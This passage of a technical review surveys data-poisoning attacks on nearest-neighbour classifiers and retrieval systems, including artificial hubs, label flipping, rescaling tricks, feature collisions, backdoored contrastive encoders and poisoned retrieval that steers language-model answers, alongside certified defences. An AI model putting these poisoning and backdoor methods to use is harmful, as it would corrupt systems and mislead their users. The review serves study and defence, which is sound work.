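A short calculation explains most of the rise. Suppose that each of d features varies independently around zero with a variance of 1. A typical example then lies about √d from the mean of the data, but about √(2d) from another typical example. In 32 dimensions these distances are 5.7 and 8. A poison at the mean is thus much closer to a typical target than a typical training example is. Even with 128 training examples, the nearest of them is usually a little farther from the target than the mean is. In two dimensions there is nearly always a training example close by, and the mean has no such advantage. (The same trend suggests reducing the number of dimensions as a defence, which a later section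 examines.)

Real data are not spread evenly in every direction, so Vartanian and colleagues also attacked two real datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Each HAPT example has 561 measurements from motion sensors worn by people who were walking, sitting and so on. The classifiers used k = 1, with 10,000 training examples for MNIST and 6,000 for HAPT, and each attack aimed at 50 targets. Inserting ten poisons changed the predictions for more than half of the targets in both datasets, or at least 2.5 targets per poison. Ten poisons are 0.1% of the MNIST training set and less than 0.2% of the HAPT one. Classes that were hard to classify were not noticeably easier to attack.

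The searches had one minute per inserted point and may not have found the best points, so an attacker with more time could do better. In other respects the experiment favours the attacker. A single neighbour decides each prediction, whereas with k = 5 some targets would need three poisoned points each. The attacker also knows the 50 targets in advance and may choose any features, including pixel patterns that resemble no digit. Vartanian and colleagues note that the solver can handle limits on the features, but they do not report how much such limits would weaken the attack on images.

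### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who relabels chooses only which existing examples to change, not where to place new points, but there are roughly 3 × 10³³ ways to pick ten examples out of 10,000. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that comes provably close to the best choice when there are two labels and k is odd. The attacker may flip m labels and wants the prediction to differ from the true label for as many inputs as possible. In the basic version, the inputs are the n training examples themselves, and a variant handles a separate test set.

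The algorithm has three steps:

1. It splits the data at random into clusters, larger where examples are sparse and smaller where they are dense, so that most inputs land in the same cluster as all their k nearest neighbours.
2. Within each cluster it tries every possible set of flips, and records the most predictions that one flip can change, that two flips can change, and so on up to m.
3. It divides the m flips among the clusters by dynamic programming, a method that builds the best overall division from the best divisions over fewer clusters.

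Suppose there are two clusters. In the first, one flip changes one prediction and two flips change four. In the second, one flip changes two predictions and two flips change three. An attacker who has two flips and always picks the one that changes the most additional predictions will start in the second cluster and change three in total. Dynamic programming compares every way to divide the flips between the clusters, so it puts both in the first and changes four.

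Let A(i, j) be the largest number of predictions that j flips can change in the first i clusters. For each t from 0 to j, the algorithm adds A(i − 1, t) to the largest number of predictions that the other j − t flips can change in cluster i. A(i, j) is the largest of these sums.

The chosen points may change fewer predictions than the optimum because a cluster boundary can separate an input from some of its neighbours. The attacker chooses a tolerance ε, and the random split separates an input from each of its k neighbours with probability at most ε/k. The probability that it separates the input from at least one of them is therefore at most ε. On average, boundaries affect at most εn inputs, so the expected number of changed predictions is at least the optimum minus εn.

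For an attacker with a small budget, this guarantee is weak. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, the shortfall can be 100 predictions. If the ten best flips would change only 60 predictions, the guarantee promises nothing. A smaller ε would help, but the theorem puts the running time at

n × 2^(2^O(d + k/ε)),

where O(·) stands for a constant multiple. The time grows only in proportion to n, but doubly exponentially in the dimension, in k and in 1/ε. Even this may be optimistic. In the description of the algorithm, the bound on the size of a cluster has d multiplied by k/ε in its exponent, so the argument as printed seems to support a sum only after replacing it with something closer to a product.

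The difference hardly matters for realistic data. In two dimensions, with k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows a single cluster to hold more than 10⁴⁸ examples. A cluster could therefore contain the whole training set, and searching it exhaustively would mean trying every subset of the data. Ihara Centurion and colleagues report no experiments. They show that near-optimal relabelling is possible in linear time when the dimension, k and the tolerance are fixed, but their result does not give an attacker a usable program.

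### Examples that are everyone's neighbours

A practical attacker can instead rank the training examples by how many inputs they vote on, since relabelling an example affects only the inputs that have it among their k nearest neighbours. Within a training set, each example has k nearest neighbours, so the average example is among the k nearest neighbours of exactly k others. If every example's count were close to this average, relabelling could never change many predictions per flipped label. With k = 5, two labels and unanimous votes, changing a prediction requires flipping three of its five voters. An example that votes in five neighbourhoods can therefore account for fewer than two changed predictions on average, while one that votes in 300 could account for up to 100 if the other flipped examples vote in the same neighbourhoods.

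Some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) attributed hubs to high dimensionality, developing work they had first presented in 2009. They generated 10,000 random points and counted how many other points had each one among their five nearest neighbours. In three dimensions the counts were close to symmetric around five. In 100 dimensions most points had very low counts, while a few points drawn from a normal distribution had counts in the hundreds. The skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.1 in three dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

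Hubs lie close to the mean of the data, for the same reason that a poison at the mean reaches so many targets. In 100 dimensions, a typical normally distributed point is about 10 from the mean and 14.1 from other points. A point two standard deviations closer to the mean is about 13.1 from the others. The spread of these distances is below 1, so being closer by 1 places the central point among the nearest neighbours of a great many other points. Radovanović and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, this difference in distance grows with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough.

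They also examined 50 real data sets, where the pattern was similar but weaker. Real data usually form several clusters, and the hubs tend to be near their centres. Features also depend on one another, so the data vary in fewer independent directions than there are features. The skewness correlated more strongly with this lower, intrinsic dimension (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of features (0.62). Two thousand film reviews, each described by 11,885 word frequencies, had a skewness of 8.8.

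A radius-nearest-neighbour classifier, which counts all training points within a fixed distance as neighbours, may be less affected by hubs. Radovanović and colleagues state that hubs do not occur when neighbours are defined this way. That is plausible for evenly spread data but doubtful for data that are densest near a centre, where a central example lies within the radius of more inputs than a peripheral one.

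### What happens when hubs have wrong labels

Tomašev and Buza, in *Hubness-aware kNN Classification of High-dimensional Data in Presence of Label Noise*, measured the damage by relabelling 30% of the training examples in several subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and classifying the rest with k = 5. In one version they picked the examples uniformly at random. In the other, an example's chance of selection was proportional to the number of neighbourhoods it appeared in. They also tested a modified classifier, h-FNN, in which each neighbour votes in proportion to the labels of the training examples that have it as a neighbour, instead of voting with its own label.

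| Average accuracy on the ImageNet subsets | kNN, k = 5 | h-FNN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| 30% relabelled, chosen uniformly | 70.5% | 79.6% |
| 30% relabelled, hubs chosen more often | 43.8% | 79.2% |

The same number of wrong labels lowered kNN's accuracy by 9 percentage points in one case and 36 in the other. An attacker who relabelled the biggest hubs, rather than selecting points at random, would presumably do more harm. But the experiment relabelled 30% of the training set, which is far more than a few points, so it does not establish how much damage ten or twenty relabelled hubs would cause.

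The results for h-FNN are impressive because a relabelled hub's vote depends on the labels of the training examples that have it as a neighbour. If there are 300 such examples, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of their labels. But Tomašev and Buza aimed their noise at ordinary kNN, not at h-FNN. An attacker who knew h-FNN was in use might insert poisons beside isolated targets. If no training example has a poison as a neighbour, h-FNN bases the poison's vote on the average for its labelled class, and the attacker chooses that label.

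An attacker can find hubs without the whole training set. Tomašev and Buza suggest sampling similar data, querying the system and counting which examples come back, or looking near cluster centres. They also tested a cruder method on 5,574 text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Hubs in this collection tended to be short messages with little distinctive content, so the simulated attacker relabelled the messages with the lowest total weight of distinctive character sequences. At relabelling rates of 5% to 20%, this produced more mismatches between messages and their neighbours than choosing messages at random, even when the random choice was weighted by true hub counts.

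The best evidence that very few points can be enough comes from an accident. In a collection of 2,731 images in three classes, a file error had replaced the features of five images with zeros. The accuracy of a kNN with k = 5 fell to 21.2%, worse than always guessing the most common class. The features were counts of 1,000 kinds of small visual pattern, scaled to the same total T for every image, and the distance was the sum of absolute differences. A blank image is therefore T away from every real image. Two real images that share a fraction s of their patterns are 2T(1 − s) apart, which is more than T whenever they share less than half. Most pairs of images shared less than that, so the five blank images could be the five nearest neighbours of nearly any input. An attacker able to alter five feature lists could do the same on purpose, although a simple check for blank entries would catch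 this version of the attack.

### Making hubs to order

Recent attacks on search systems insert artificial hubs. These systems retrieve the stored items whose embeddings are nearest to the query's, without using votes or labels, so results from the attacks apply only partly to classifiers. However, the attacks address two weaknesses of the experiments on MNIST and HAPT, in which the attacker knew the targets and could insert impossible images.

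In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) changed each pixel of an ordinary image by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels to move the image's embedding towards the average embedding of 100 sample queries. After they added one such image to a gallery of 5,000, it was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries. The most frequent natural hub (an unmodified image that is the top result for many queries) came first for 102.

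For a classifier with k = 1, the equivalent would be one clean-label poison that determines 84% of all predictions. Classifiers are probably less vulnerable, because their inputs and training examples usually come from the same region of embedding space. The queries here were captions and the stored items were images. Text and image embeddings tend to occupy different regions, so a poison can be closer to the captions than any real image is.

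*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the empty space around the centre of the data. Without knowing any queries, the attacker inserts vectors close to the mean of the stored embeddings. When these poisons amounted to about 1% of the database, they made up roughly 30% of the ten nearest results. The figure rose to about 80% when the attacker divided the data into clusters and spread the same share of poisons over the cluster centres. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the stored embeddings still achieved more than half the effect of one who could see them all.

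If a kNN with k = 10 voted among such results, about eight of the ten neighbours would be poisons on average, and the attacker's label would usually win. But Li and colleagues did not test a classifier, and poisoning 1% of a database with hundreds of thousands of entries takes thousands of poisons. A defender can also easily spot hubs on this scale by counting how many queries retrieve each item. In *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) used a detector based largely on such counts to find 90% of inserted hubs while flagging 0.2% of items.

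An attacker needs fewer poisons when the targets resemble one another. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, attack text search by adding passages whose embeddings point towards the average of a sample of queries. Choosing several passages is the same covering problem that Vartanian and colleagues face, and the best choice is again NP-hard to find. Ben-Tov and Sharif divide the sample queries into clusters and write one passage for each, which mostly worked better in their tests than choosing passages greedily. When all the queries concerned one topic, such as a public figure, poisoning at most one passage in a million was enough to place poisons among the top results for most queries, including queries the attacker had not seen. Queries on unrelated subjects required a much larger share of poisons.

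## Changing a prediction through k, feature scaling or learned features

An attacker who cannot outvote a target's neighbours can instead try to change how many neighbours vote, how much each feature counts towards the distance, or how an encoder turns an input into features. The prediction depends on all three, and data from outsiders can affect each of them.

### Poisons that change k

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) calls a poison's influence direct if it changes which examples are nearest to the target, and indirect if it changes k. In the paper's example of indirect influence, the target's three nearest neighbours are two stars and a triangle, and the next two are triangles. With k = 3, the prediction is "star", by two votes to one. A poison outside the three nearest neighbours changes k from 3 to 5, so the prediction becomes "triangle",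 by three votes to two.

The poison does this by changing how many mistakes each k makes in cross-validation. A small group of examples far from the target is enough to change which k makes the fewest. Suppose that five stars lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 cm from the centre, and that one triangle lies at the centre. Adjacent stars are about 1.18 cm apart, so every star's nearest neighbour is the triangle. The owner uses leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from all the others. With k = 3, all five stars are classified correctly by two votes to one, and only the triangle is misclassified. With k = 5, the result is the same, but the vote for each star is four to one.

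Now the attacker inserts a second triangle at the centre. With k = 3, every star has two triangles and one star as neighbours, so all seven examples are misclassified. With k = 5, every star has three stars and two triangles as neighbours, so only the triangles are misclassified. If k = 3 previously made three fewer mistakes than k = 5 over the whole training set, k = 5 makes fewer after this one insertion.

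| Mistakes in cross-validation | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon group, before | 1 | 1 |
| Pentagon group, after one insertion | 7 | 2 |
| Whole training set, before | 10 | 13 |
| Whole training set, after one insertion | 16 | 14 |

The target can be anywhere else in the feature space. An analyst who wants to rule out direct influence has to consider only poisons near the target, but indirect influence can come from anywhere in the training set, as Li, Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*. It can also defeat a certificate that takes k as given. If a target's three nearest neighbours are stars and the next four are triangles, the vote at k = 3 is unanimous and the formula of Jia and colleagues certifies it against one poison. If one poison moves k to 7, the triangles win by four to three. (A later section covers proofs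 that include the tuning of k.)

This is a clumsy way to attack one chosen target. It requires two candidate values of k that are nearly tied, a target on which they disagree, and an attacker who knows enough of the training set to predict the mistakes. If the owner divides the data at random, the attacker cannot know the division either. The new k also changes predictions for other inputs, some of them for the better. When the owner tries every value in a wide range, such as 1 to 5,000, neighbouring values probably make almost the same number of mistakes, so poisoned points can easily shift k slightly, but a small shift rarely changes a vote. An owner who fixes k in advance, as the cell-annotation software does with its 500 neighbours, is not exposed to this attack.

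### One extreme value that rescales a feature

Features often come in different units, and without rescaling, the feature with the largest numbers dominates the distance. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its range in the training set. That range depends on only two examples, the ones with the smallest and largest values.

Suppose that feature 1 runs from 0 to 1 and feature 2 from 0 to 100. The target is at (0.5, 50), an example of class A is at (0.6, 52) and an example of class B is at (0.52, 90). After both features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the A example differs from the target by 0.10 in feature 1 and 0.02 in feature 2, while the B example differs by 0.02 and 0.40, so A is much closer. The attacker then inserts one example whose second feature is 10,000. This makes the range of feature 2 a hundred times wider, so the differences in that feature shrink to 0.0002 for A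 and 0.004 for B, and B becomes the closer example.

| Distance from the target after rescaling | A | B | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 runs from 0 to 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | A |
| Feature 2 runs from 0 to 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | B |

With k = 1, the prediction changes from A to B. The poison is about as far from the target as an example can be, so it never votes and its label doesn't matter. A less extreme value would also work, as long as it is above about 408. The insertion affects every other input too, because feature 2 now contributes almost nothing to the distances. If that feature carried most of the information, accuracy would fall everywhere, and the owner would be more likely to notice.

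Deleting an example can have the opposite effect. If one clean example has a value of 400 for feature 2 and all the others range from 0 to 100, removing it cuts the range to a quarter, so feature 2 counts four times as much.

Many owners divide by the standard deviation instead of the range, which weakens the attack but does not stop it. For 1,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the standard deviation is about 29, and one added value of 10,000 raises it to about 316. Feature 2 then shrinks elevenfold instead of a hundredfold, but the attacker can make it shrink further by inserting a larger number. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is a much safer scale, because one insertion moves each percentile by at most one place in the sorted list. Inserted points cannot change fixed limits, such as 0 to 255 for the brightness of a pixel. Cosine distance between embeddings depends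 only on the two items compared, so this attack does not work on it unless the owner first centres or rescales the embeddings using the whole collection.

A simple range check would find a value of 10,000 in a column whose other values are at most 100. It would be less useful for incomes or word counts, where a few genuine values are often far larger than the rest.

Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, study the general case of an attacker who alters raw data before the owner transforms them. Their experiments attack linear regression, not kNN, and they mention centring and normalising but work through other transformations. They calculate how the transformed data change with the raw data and how the fitted model changes with the transformed data, then multiply the two to find which raw values to alter. In tests on synthetic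 series of 100 values, alterations with a total Euclidean length of 0.25 more than halved the attacker's loss when the target model was fairly close to the original. The method does not transfer directly to kNN, because it needs smooth responses and a kNN vote changes in jumps.

Their main case, forecasting from a time series, matters for counting an attacker's budget. A model that predicts each value from the previous seven is trained on overlapping windows, so one raw value appears as a feature in seven training examples and as the target in an eighth. A kNN that stores such windows would have the same overlap, so an attacker who falsifies a single measurement could alter eight training examples.

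### Clean-label poisons beside the target

When a neural network computes the features, two images can look quite different to a person and still be close together in feature space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use this to make clean-label poisons. The attacker picks a target image t and a base image b from the class he wants the target to receive. He then looks for the image x that minimises

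‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) stands for the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's, and the second is small when its pixels are close to those of the base image. The constant β sets the balance between them. Starting from b, the algorithm alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to b. If the base is a dog and the target a fish, the result looks like the original photograph of a dog, and an honest annotator will label it "dog", but its features nearly match those of one particular fish. This is called a feature collision.

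Shafahi and colleagues built the attack against neural networks. In their first experiment, the owner retrains only the last layer of a pretrained image network, using 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target and a single poison in the training set. The network mislabelled every target, while its accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The retrained layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit any labels, and Shafahi and colleagues do not expect a perfect success rate in general.

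The attack by Shafahi and colleagues should carry over to a kNN that votes on the same features. A kNN only has to store the poison, whereas a neural network has to learn from it before the target's label changes. In their experiments, the boundary between the classes turned by 23 degrees on average. They stopped adjusting a poison after 1,000 rounds or once it was within 3 units of the target in feature space, which was the smallest distance between any two training images. A poison that close is probably nearer to the target than any clean example, which would be enough to change the prediction when k = 1. With k = 5, the attacker needs at most three such poisons and can make them from different photographs so that they don't look like copies. The attacker also has to know the encoder, but many encoders are public.

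Retraining the whole network makes the attack harder. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all of a smaller network, a single poison failed because retraining changed the early layers and moved the poison's features back among those of its labelled class. With 50 poisons, each containing a faint copy of the target, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. A kNN on a frozen encoder lacks this correction. If the owner fine-tunes the encoder on the collected examples before storing them, the poisons may well move away from the target, so using a public encoder unchanged, though convenient, looks more vulnerable.

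Some clean-label attacks transfer less well to kNN. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a convex polytope attack, which an attacker can use without knowing the exact network. It places several poisons in feature space so that the target lies between them. If a linear classifier puts all the poisons on one side of its flat boundary, it must put the target on that side too, however far apart the poisons are. A kNN uses only the nearest points, so if the poisons lie 5 units from the target and the clean neighbours lie 3 units away, the attack changes the linear classifier's prediction but not the kNN's.

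A collision also leaves a trace, because the poison sits among examples of the target's class but has a different label. Neighbour filters look for this disagreement, and a later section examines how well they find it. Other traces fade as the poison moves closer to the target. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proves this for kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Once the poison is much closer to the target than the distance over which similarity fades, moving it even closer hardly changes its effect on the prediction. But the extra curvature it adds to the model's loss, which some detectors measure, shrinks with the square of the poison's distance from the target.

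Recent attacks on retrieval use the same idea on image and text embeddings. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) plants image-text pairs in a database whose nearest items are retrieved and passed to a language model. With five poisons, retrieval success was close to 100% when the system retrieved at most five items. The language model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time with clean-label poisons and about 100% of the time with openly false ones. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that an attacker can hijack retrieval without access to users' queries by aiming poisons at cluster centres, as in the vector-database attack described earlier. Both experiments measure retrieval and the resulting answers, not a vote over labels.

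### When one poison moves the clean examples

With a frozen encoder and no rescaling, an inserted example cannot change the distance between the target and a clean example. Some newer models lack this property because they compute features from the whole set of labelled examples. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. They predict the label of a new row from a set of labelled rows, called the context, without further training. The context has the same role as the stored examples of a kNN.

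In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) attacked two such models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 30 datasets with two classes and at most 2,400 context rows. The simulated attacker replaced one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target row that carried the wrong label. Averaged over the datasets, one copy changed 65% of TabPFN's correct predictions and 53% of TabICL's, and three copies changed nearly all of them. In a control test, the same copies with the true label changed almost none. The attack had little effect on predictions for other rows, with an average change of at most 0.001 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks one class above the other.

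TabPFN is closer to kNN because its last step is a weighted vote among all the context rows, with weights calculated from learned features. For the targets that one poison flipped, the clean rows of the wrong class held 11% of the weight before the attack. Afterwards the poison held 31%, which is not enough to win the vote alone, but the share of the clean wrong-class rows had risen to 45%, leaving the true class with 23%. Most of the weight behind the wrong prediction therefore came from clean rows. With three poisons, the copies held 72% of the weight and could usually win the vote without the clean rows.

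In TabICL, inserting a poisoned row can move the target itself in feature space. Before the attack, an average of 1.1 of the target's 25 nearest clean rows belonged to the wrong class. After one insertion, the average was 20.7 for the targets that flipped. TabICL uses a small neural network to predict the label from the target's features, rather than a vote among these neighbours. But a kNN with k = 25 on those features would usually have given the wrong label too, by about 21 votes to 4, even with the poisoned row excluded from the vote.

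These poisons are easy to find because they are exact duplicates of the row to be classified, and Alparslan chose them partly for that reason. A single poison never succeeded when the context also held a genuine duplicate with the true label. The data were tables of numbers, so the percentages may not apply to images or text. But the experiment undermines an assumption behind vote-counting certificates, that one insertion replaces at most one vote. If the features depend on the other stored examples, one insertion can replace nearly all the votes.

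### Poisoned encoders

An attacker can also corrupt the data that train the encoder. Many encoders use contrastive learning, which needs no labels. It adjusts the network so that two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops, come to have similar features. The training images often come from the web, where anyone can post images.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, describe an attack called CTRL. The attacker takes images of one class, say trucks, and adds a faint repeating colour pattern that survives cropping. This pattern is the trigger. In a simplified model, the features of a truck x with trigger r are a mixture,

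f(x with r) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r),

where α is the strength of the trigger. Training increases the similarity between two versions of this image. When one multiplies out that similarity, one of the terms is α(1 − α) times the similarity between the truck's features and the trigger's. Training therefore pulls trucks and the trigger together, and later any image with the trigger, whatever it depicts, gets features like a truck's. The factor α(1 − α) is close to zero when α is near 0 or 1, which suggests that the trigger should be neither too weak nor too strong.

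To test this, Li, Pang and colleagues put the trigger on 1,000 images and looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each among altered versions of 8,000 clean images. As the trigger grew stronger, the share of neighbours from the attacker's class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. At the peak, a kNN with k = 100 would assign the attacker's label to every image with the trigger, although all 100 neighbours were clean and correctly labelled. Under a certificate based on the vote gap, that wrong prediction would count as safe against at least 49 poisoned points. The attack's main success rates come from a small neural classifier, not from kNN. With 1% of the training images poisoned, these rates were 62% to 85% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 20% to 39% on the more varied ImageNet-100.

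Results like these depend heavily on how the owner trains the encoder. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks under the same conditions, poisoning 1% of the images and using four contrastive learning methods. They assessed the encoders separately from any classifier that a user might later train. The ranges in the table cover the four methods, and chance would give 10% on CIFAR-10.

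| Attack | What the attacker adds to the training images | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | A small patch on images of the chosen class | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| CTRL | A faint colour pattern on images of the chosen class | 10% to 98% | Near chance |
| BLTO | A pattern optimised against a simulated encoder | 91% to 93% | About 10% lower |
| Noisy Alignment | Images of the chosen class joined to images with the trigger | Over 88% | About 85% to nearly 100% |
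| PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder | Images of the chosen class combined with target images or a trigger | About 10% | Not tested |

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder work best when the chosen class is otherwise absent from the training images. They failed here because the training set contained thousands of clean truck images, which kept the encoder from linking trucks to the poison. CTRL reached 98% with one training method but did no better than chance with another, so an attacker who does not know the training method cannot rely on CTRL.

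The most reliable attack comes from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), which poisons at most about 0.5% of the data in its own tests. Each poison is a double-width picture with an image of the chosen class on the left and an unrelated image with the trigger on the right. When training crops the picture twice, one crop often shows only the left half and the other only the right, so the network learns to give the two halves similar features. Anyone who looked at such a picture would see two images stuck together, but few people inspect millions of unlabelled images by eye, so the attack may still go unnoticed. CTRL's poisons are almost indistinguishable from ordinary photographs, but CTRL failed on ImageNet-100.

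Most of these attacks also require the attacker to put the trigger on the input at prediction time, which he cannot do to other people's photographs. Attacks on a single unaltered target exist for CLIP, an encoder that places images and their captions in one feature space. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons CLIP's training data with false texts and finds that success rises quickly once there are enough poisoned samples, then levels off at 35 per target image. This fits the hypothesis that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. If so, the huge training sets of public encoders offer less protection than they would if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the data. A classifier that uses a poisoned encoder can return the attacker's label even if its owner checks every stored example and finds nothing wrong.

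## Guarantees obtained by counting votes

The certificate described earlier gives each prediction a safe budget, the largest number of poisoned training points that provably cannot change it. Certified accuracy summarises many predictions in one figure. At a budget of e, it is the share of test inputs for which the classifier's prediction is correct and has a safe budget of at least e.

### From one prediction to a test set

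Suppose a kNN with k = 11 and two labels classifies five test inputs.

| Test input | Votes, winner to runner-up | Label correct? | Safe budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11–0 | Yes | 5 |
| 2 | 9–2 | Yes | 3 |
| 3 | 8–3 | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | 6–5 | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | 10–1 | No | 4 |

Without an attack, the accuracy is 80%. The certified accuracy is 60% for one or two poisons, 40% for three, 20% for four or five, and zero for six or more. Input 5 has the second-largest safe budget, but it doesn't count towards certified accuracy because its predicted label is wrong even without an attack.

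These percentages are lower bounds on accuracy under the worst attack. An attacker must use one poisoned training set for all five inputs, but the percentages are calculated as if he could use a different one for each. With three poisons, he could change the prediction for input 3 by relabelling three of its neighbours, or for input 4 by relabelling one. If the two inputs are far apart, changing both predictions takes four poisons, so three predictions stay correct and the true worst-case accuracy is 60%, above the lower bound of 40%.

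### Certifying several inputs together

Jia and colleagues prove a higher bound, which they call joint certification, for rNN on a group of test inputs with different predicted labels. A training example has only one label, so deleting it can remove a vote for the winning label from only one input in the group. The attacker therefore has to divide the deletions among the inputs.

Suppose P and Q are two test inputs whose circles of radius r overlap. P has seven A votes and two C votes, and Q has seven B votes and two C votes. A deletion and an insertion together count as one modification, so an attacker with a budget of three can make three of each. Both predictions have a safe budget of only two, so the attacker can change either one. For example, if he deletes three of P's As and inserts three Cs in its circle, C wins by five votes to four.

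To attack both inputs, the attacker puts the three Cs where the circles overlap. P then has seven As and five Cs, and Q has seven Bs and five Cs. He must still delete at least two As and at least two Bs, but he has only three deletions. At least one prediction therefore stays the same, so the joint bound for this pair is 50%, while counting the inputs separately gives zero. This argument would fail if A had been the winning label for both inputs, because the overlap could contain three As that vote for both, and deleting them would change both predictions.

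The general bound works the same way. Let g_i be the vote gap of input i, a_i its predicted label, b_i the runner-up and y_i the true label. After e insertions, the attacker still needs at least max(g_i − e + I(a_i > b_i), 0) deletions to change a correct prediction, where I(a_i > b_i) is the tie-breaking term from the single-prediction certificate. Sort the m inputs in the group from the largest gap to the smallest, giving those with wrong labels a gap of zero. Let w be the smallest position for which

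Σ max(g_i − e + I(a_i > b_i), 0) · I(a_i = y_i) ≤ e,

where the sum runs from i = w to m and I(a_i = y_i) is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker can change at most the inputs from w onwards, so at least w − 1 of the m predictions stay correct.

The gain is larger with more labels. An example is a set of ten correctly classified images, one of each digit, where each has a vote gap of 1,000 and ties go against the winner.

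| Budget | Deletions needed per image | Images certified separately | Images certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 501 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 9 |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | 9 |
| 750 | 250 | 0 | 7 |
| 900 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Jia and colleagues cover a whole test set by dividing it into groups and averaging the groups' bounds. Their best grouping method first sets aside inputs whose predictions could be changed by insertions alone, since grouping cannot help them, and inputs that are already safe individually. It then forms each group from the input with the largest remaining gap for each label. The result is still pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget on every group. With ten labels, the 10,000 MNIST test images form at least 1,000 groups.

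Joint certification fails for kNN because an insertion can also remove votes. Suppose P and Q have the same votes as before, but the classifier is a kNN with k = 9. Inserting three points labelled C close to both inputs pushes out the three farthest neighbours of each. If those neighbours are labelled A for P and B for Q, C wins both votes by five to four without the attacker deleting any points.

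### Bagging and Deep Partition Aggregation

When Jia and colleagues published their certificate, the two strongest competing methods also counted votes, but the votes came from whole classifiers. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) gives a guarantee for bagging, which trains many classifiers on small random samples of the training set and takes a majority vote among them. A poisoned training point can corrupt every classifier whose sample contains it.

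*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function to split the training set into separate parts and trains one neural network on each. Inserting or deleting an example affects one network, but altering an example can move it to another part and so affect two.

In a kNN, one modified example replaces at most one vote. The table compares the methods at the settings Jia and colleagues used, with k = 5,000. The bagging figure is the chance that a voter's sample contains a particular example.

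| Share of votes that one modified example can corrupt | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| kNN, 5,000 neighbours | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Bagging, samples of 20 (MNIST) or 300 (CIFAR-10) | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation, 2,500 or 500 parts | 0.08% | 0.4% |

Jia and colleagues chose these settings to give all the methods similar accuracy without an attack. Their features were histograms of oriented gradients, which count edge directions in small regions of an image, and they measured ℓ1 distances. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, or 1.7% of its 60,000 training images, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points above bagging's and 40.8 above Deep Partition Aggregation's. Joint certification contributed 15.1 of those points.

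The certified accuracies follow from these differences because Deep Partition Aggregation's must be zero at this budget. A thousand modifications can corrupt 2,000 of its 2,500 networks, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

| MNIST, 1,000 poisons | Implied certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| rNN, joint certification | 40.8% |
| rNN, each input separately | 25.7% |
| Bagging | 17.9% |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 0% |

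About two thirds of rNN's lead over bagging therefore comes from certifying inputs together. The zero for Deep Partition Aggregation is also partly due to how the budget is defined. Levine and Feizi count a modification as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. If the attacker can only insert points, 2,500 networks could withstand up to about 1,250 poisoned points.

The comparison also shows each method at only one setting of its trade-off between accuracy and safety. With 1,200 parts, Levine and Feizi's networks were 95.9% accurate on MNIST, and half of the test images were provably safe against 448 insertions or deletions. The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of parts, so using more parts raises this limit, but it also leaves each network fewer images to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, going from 50 parts to 250 cut the average network's accuracy from 56% to 35%,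 and the number of insertions or deletions against which half the test images were provably safe fell from nine to five.

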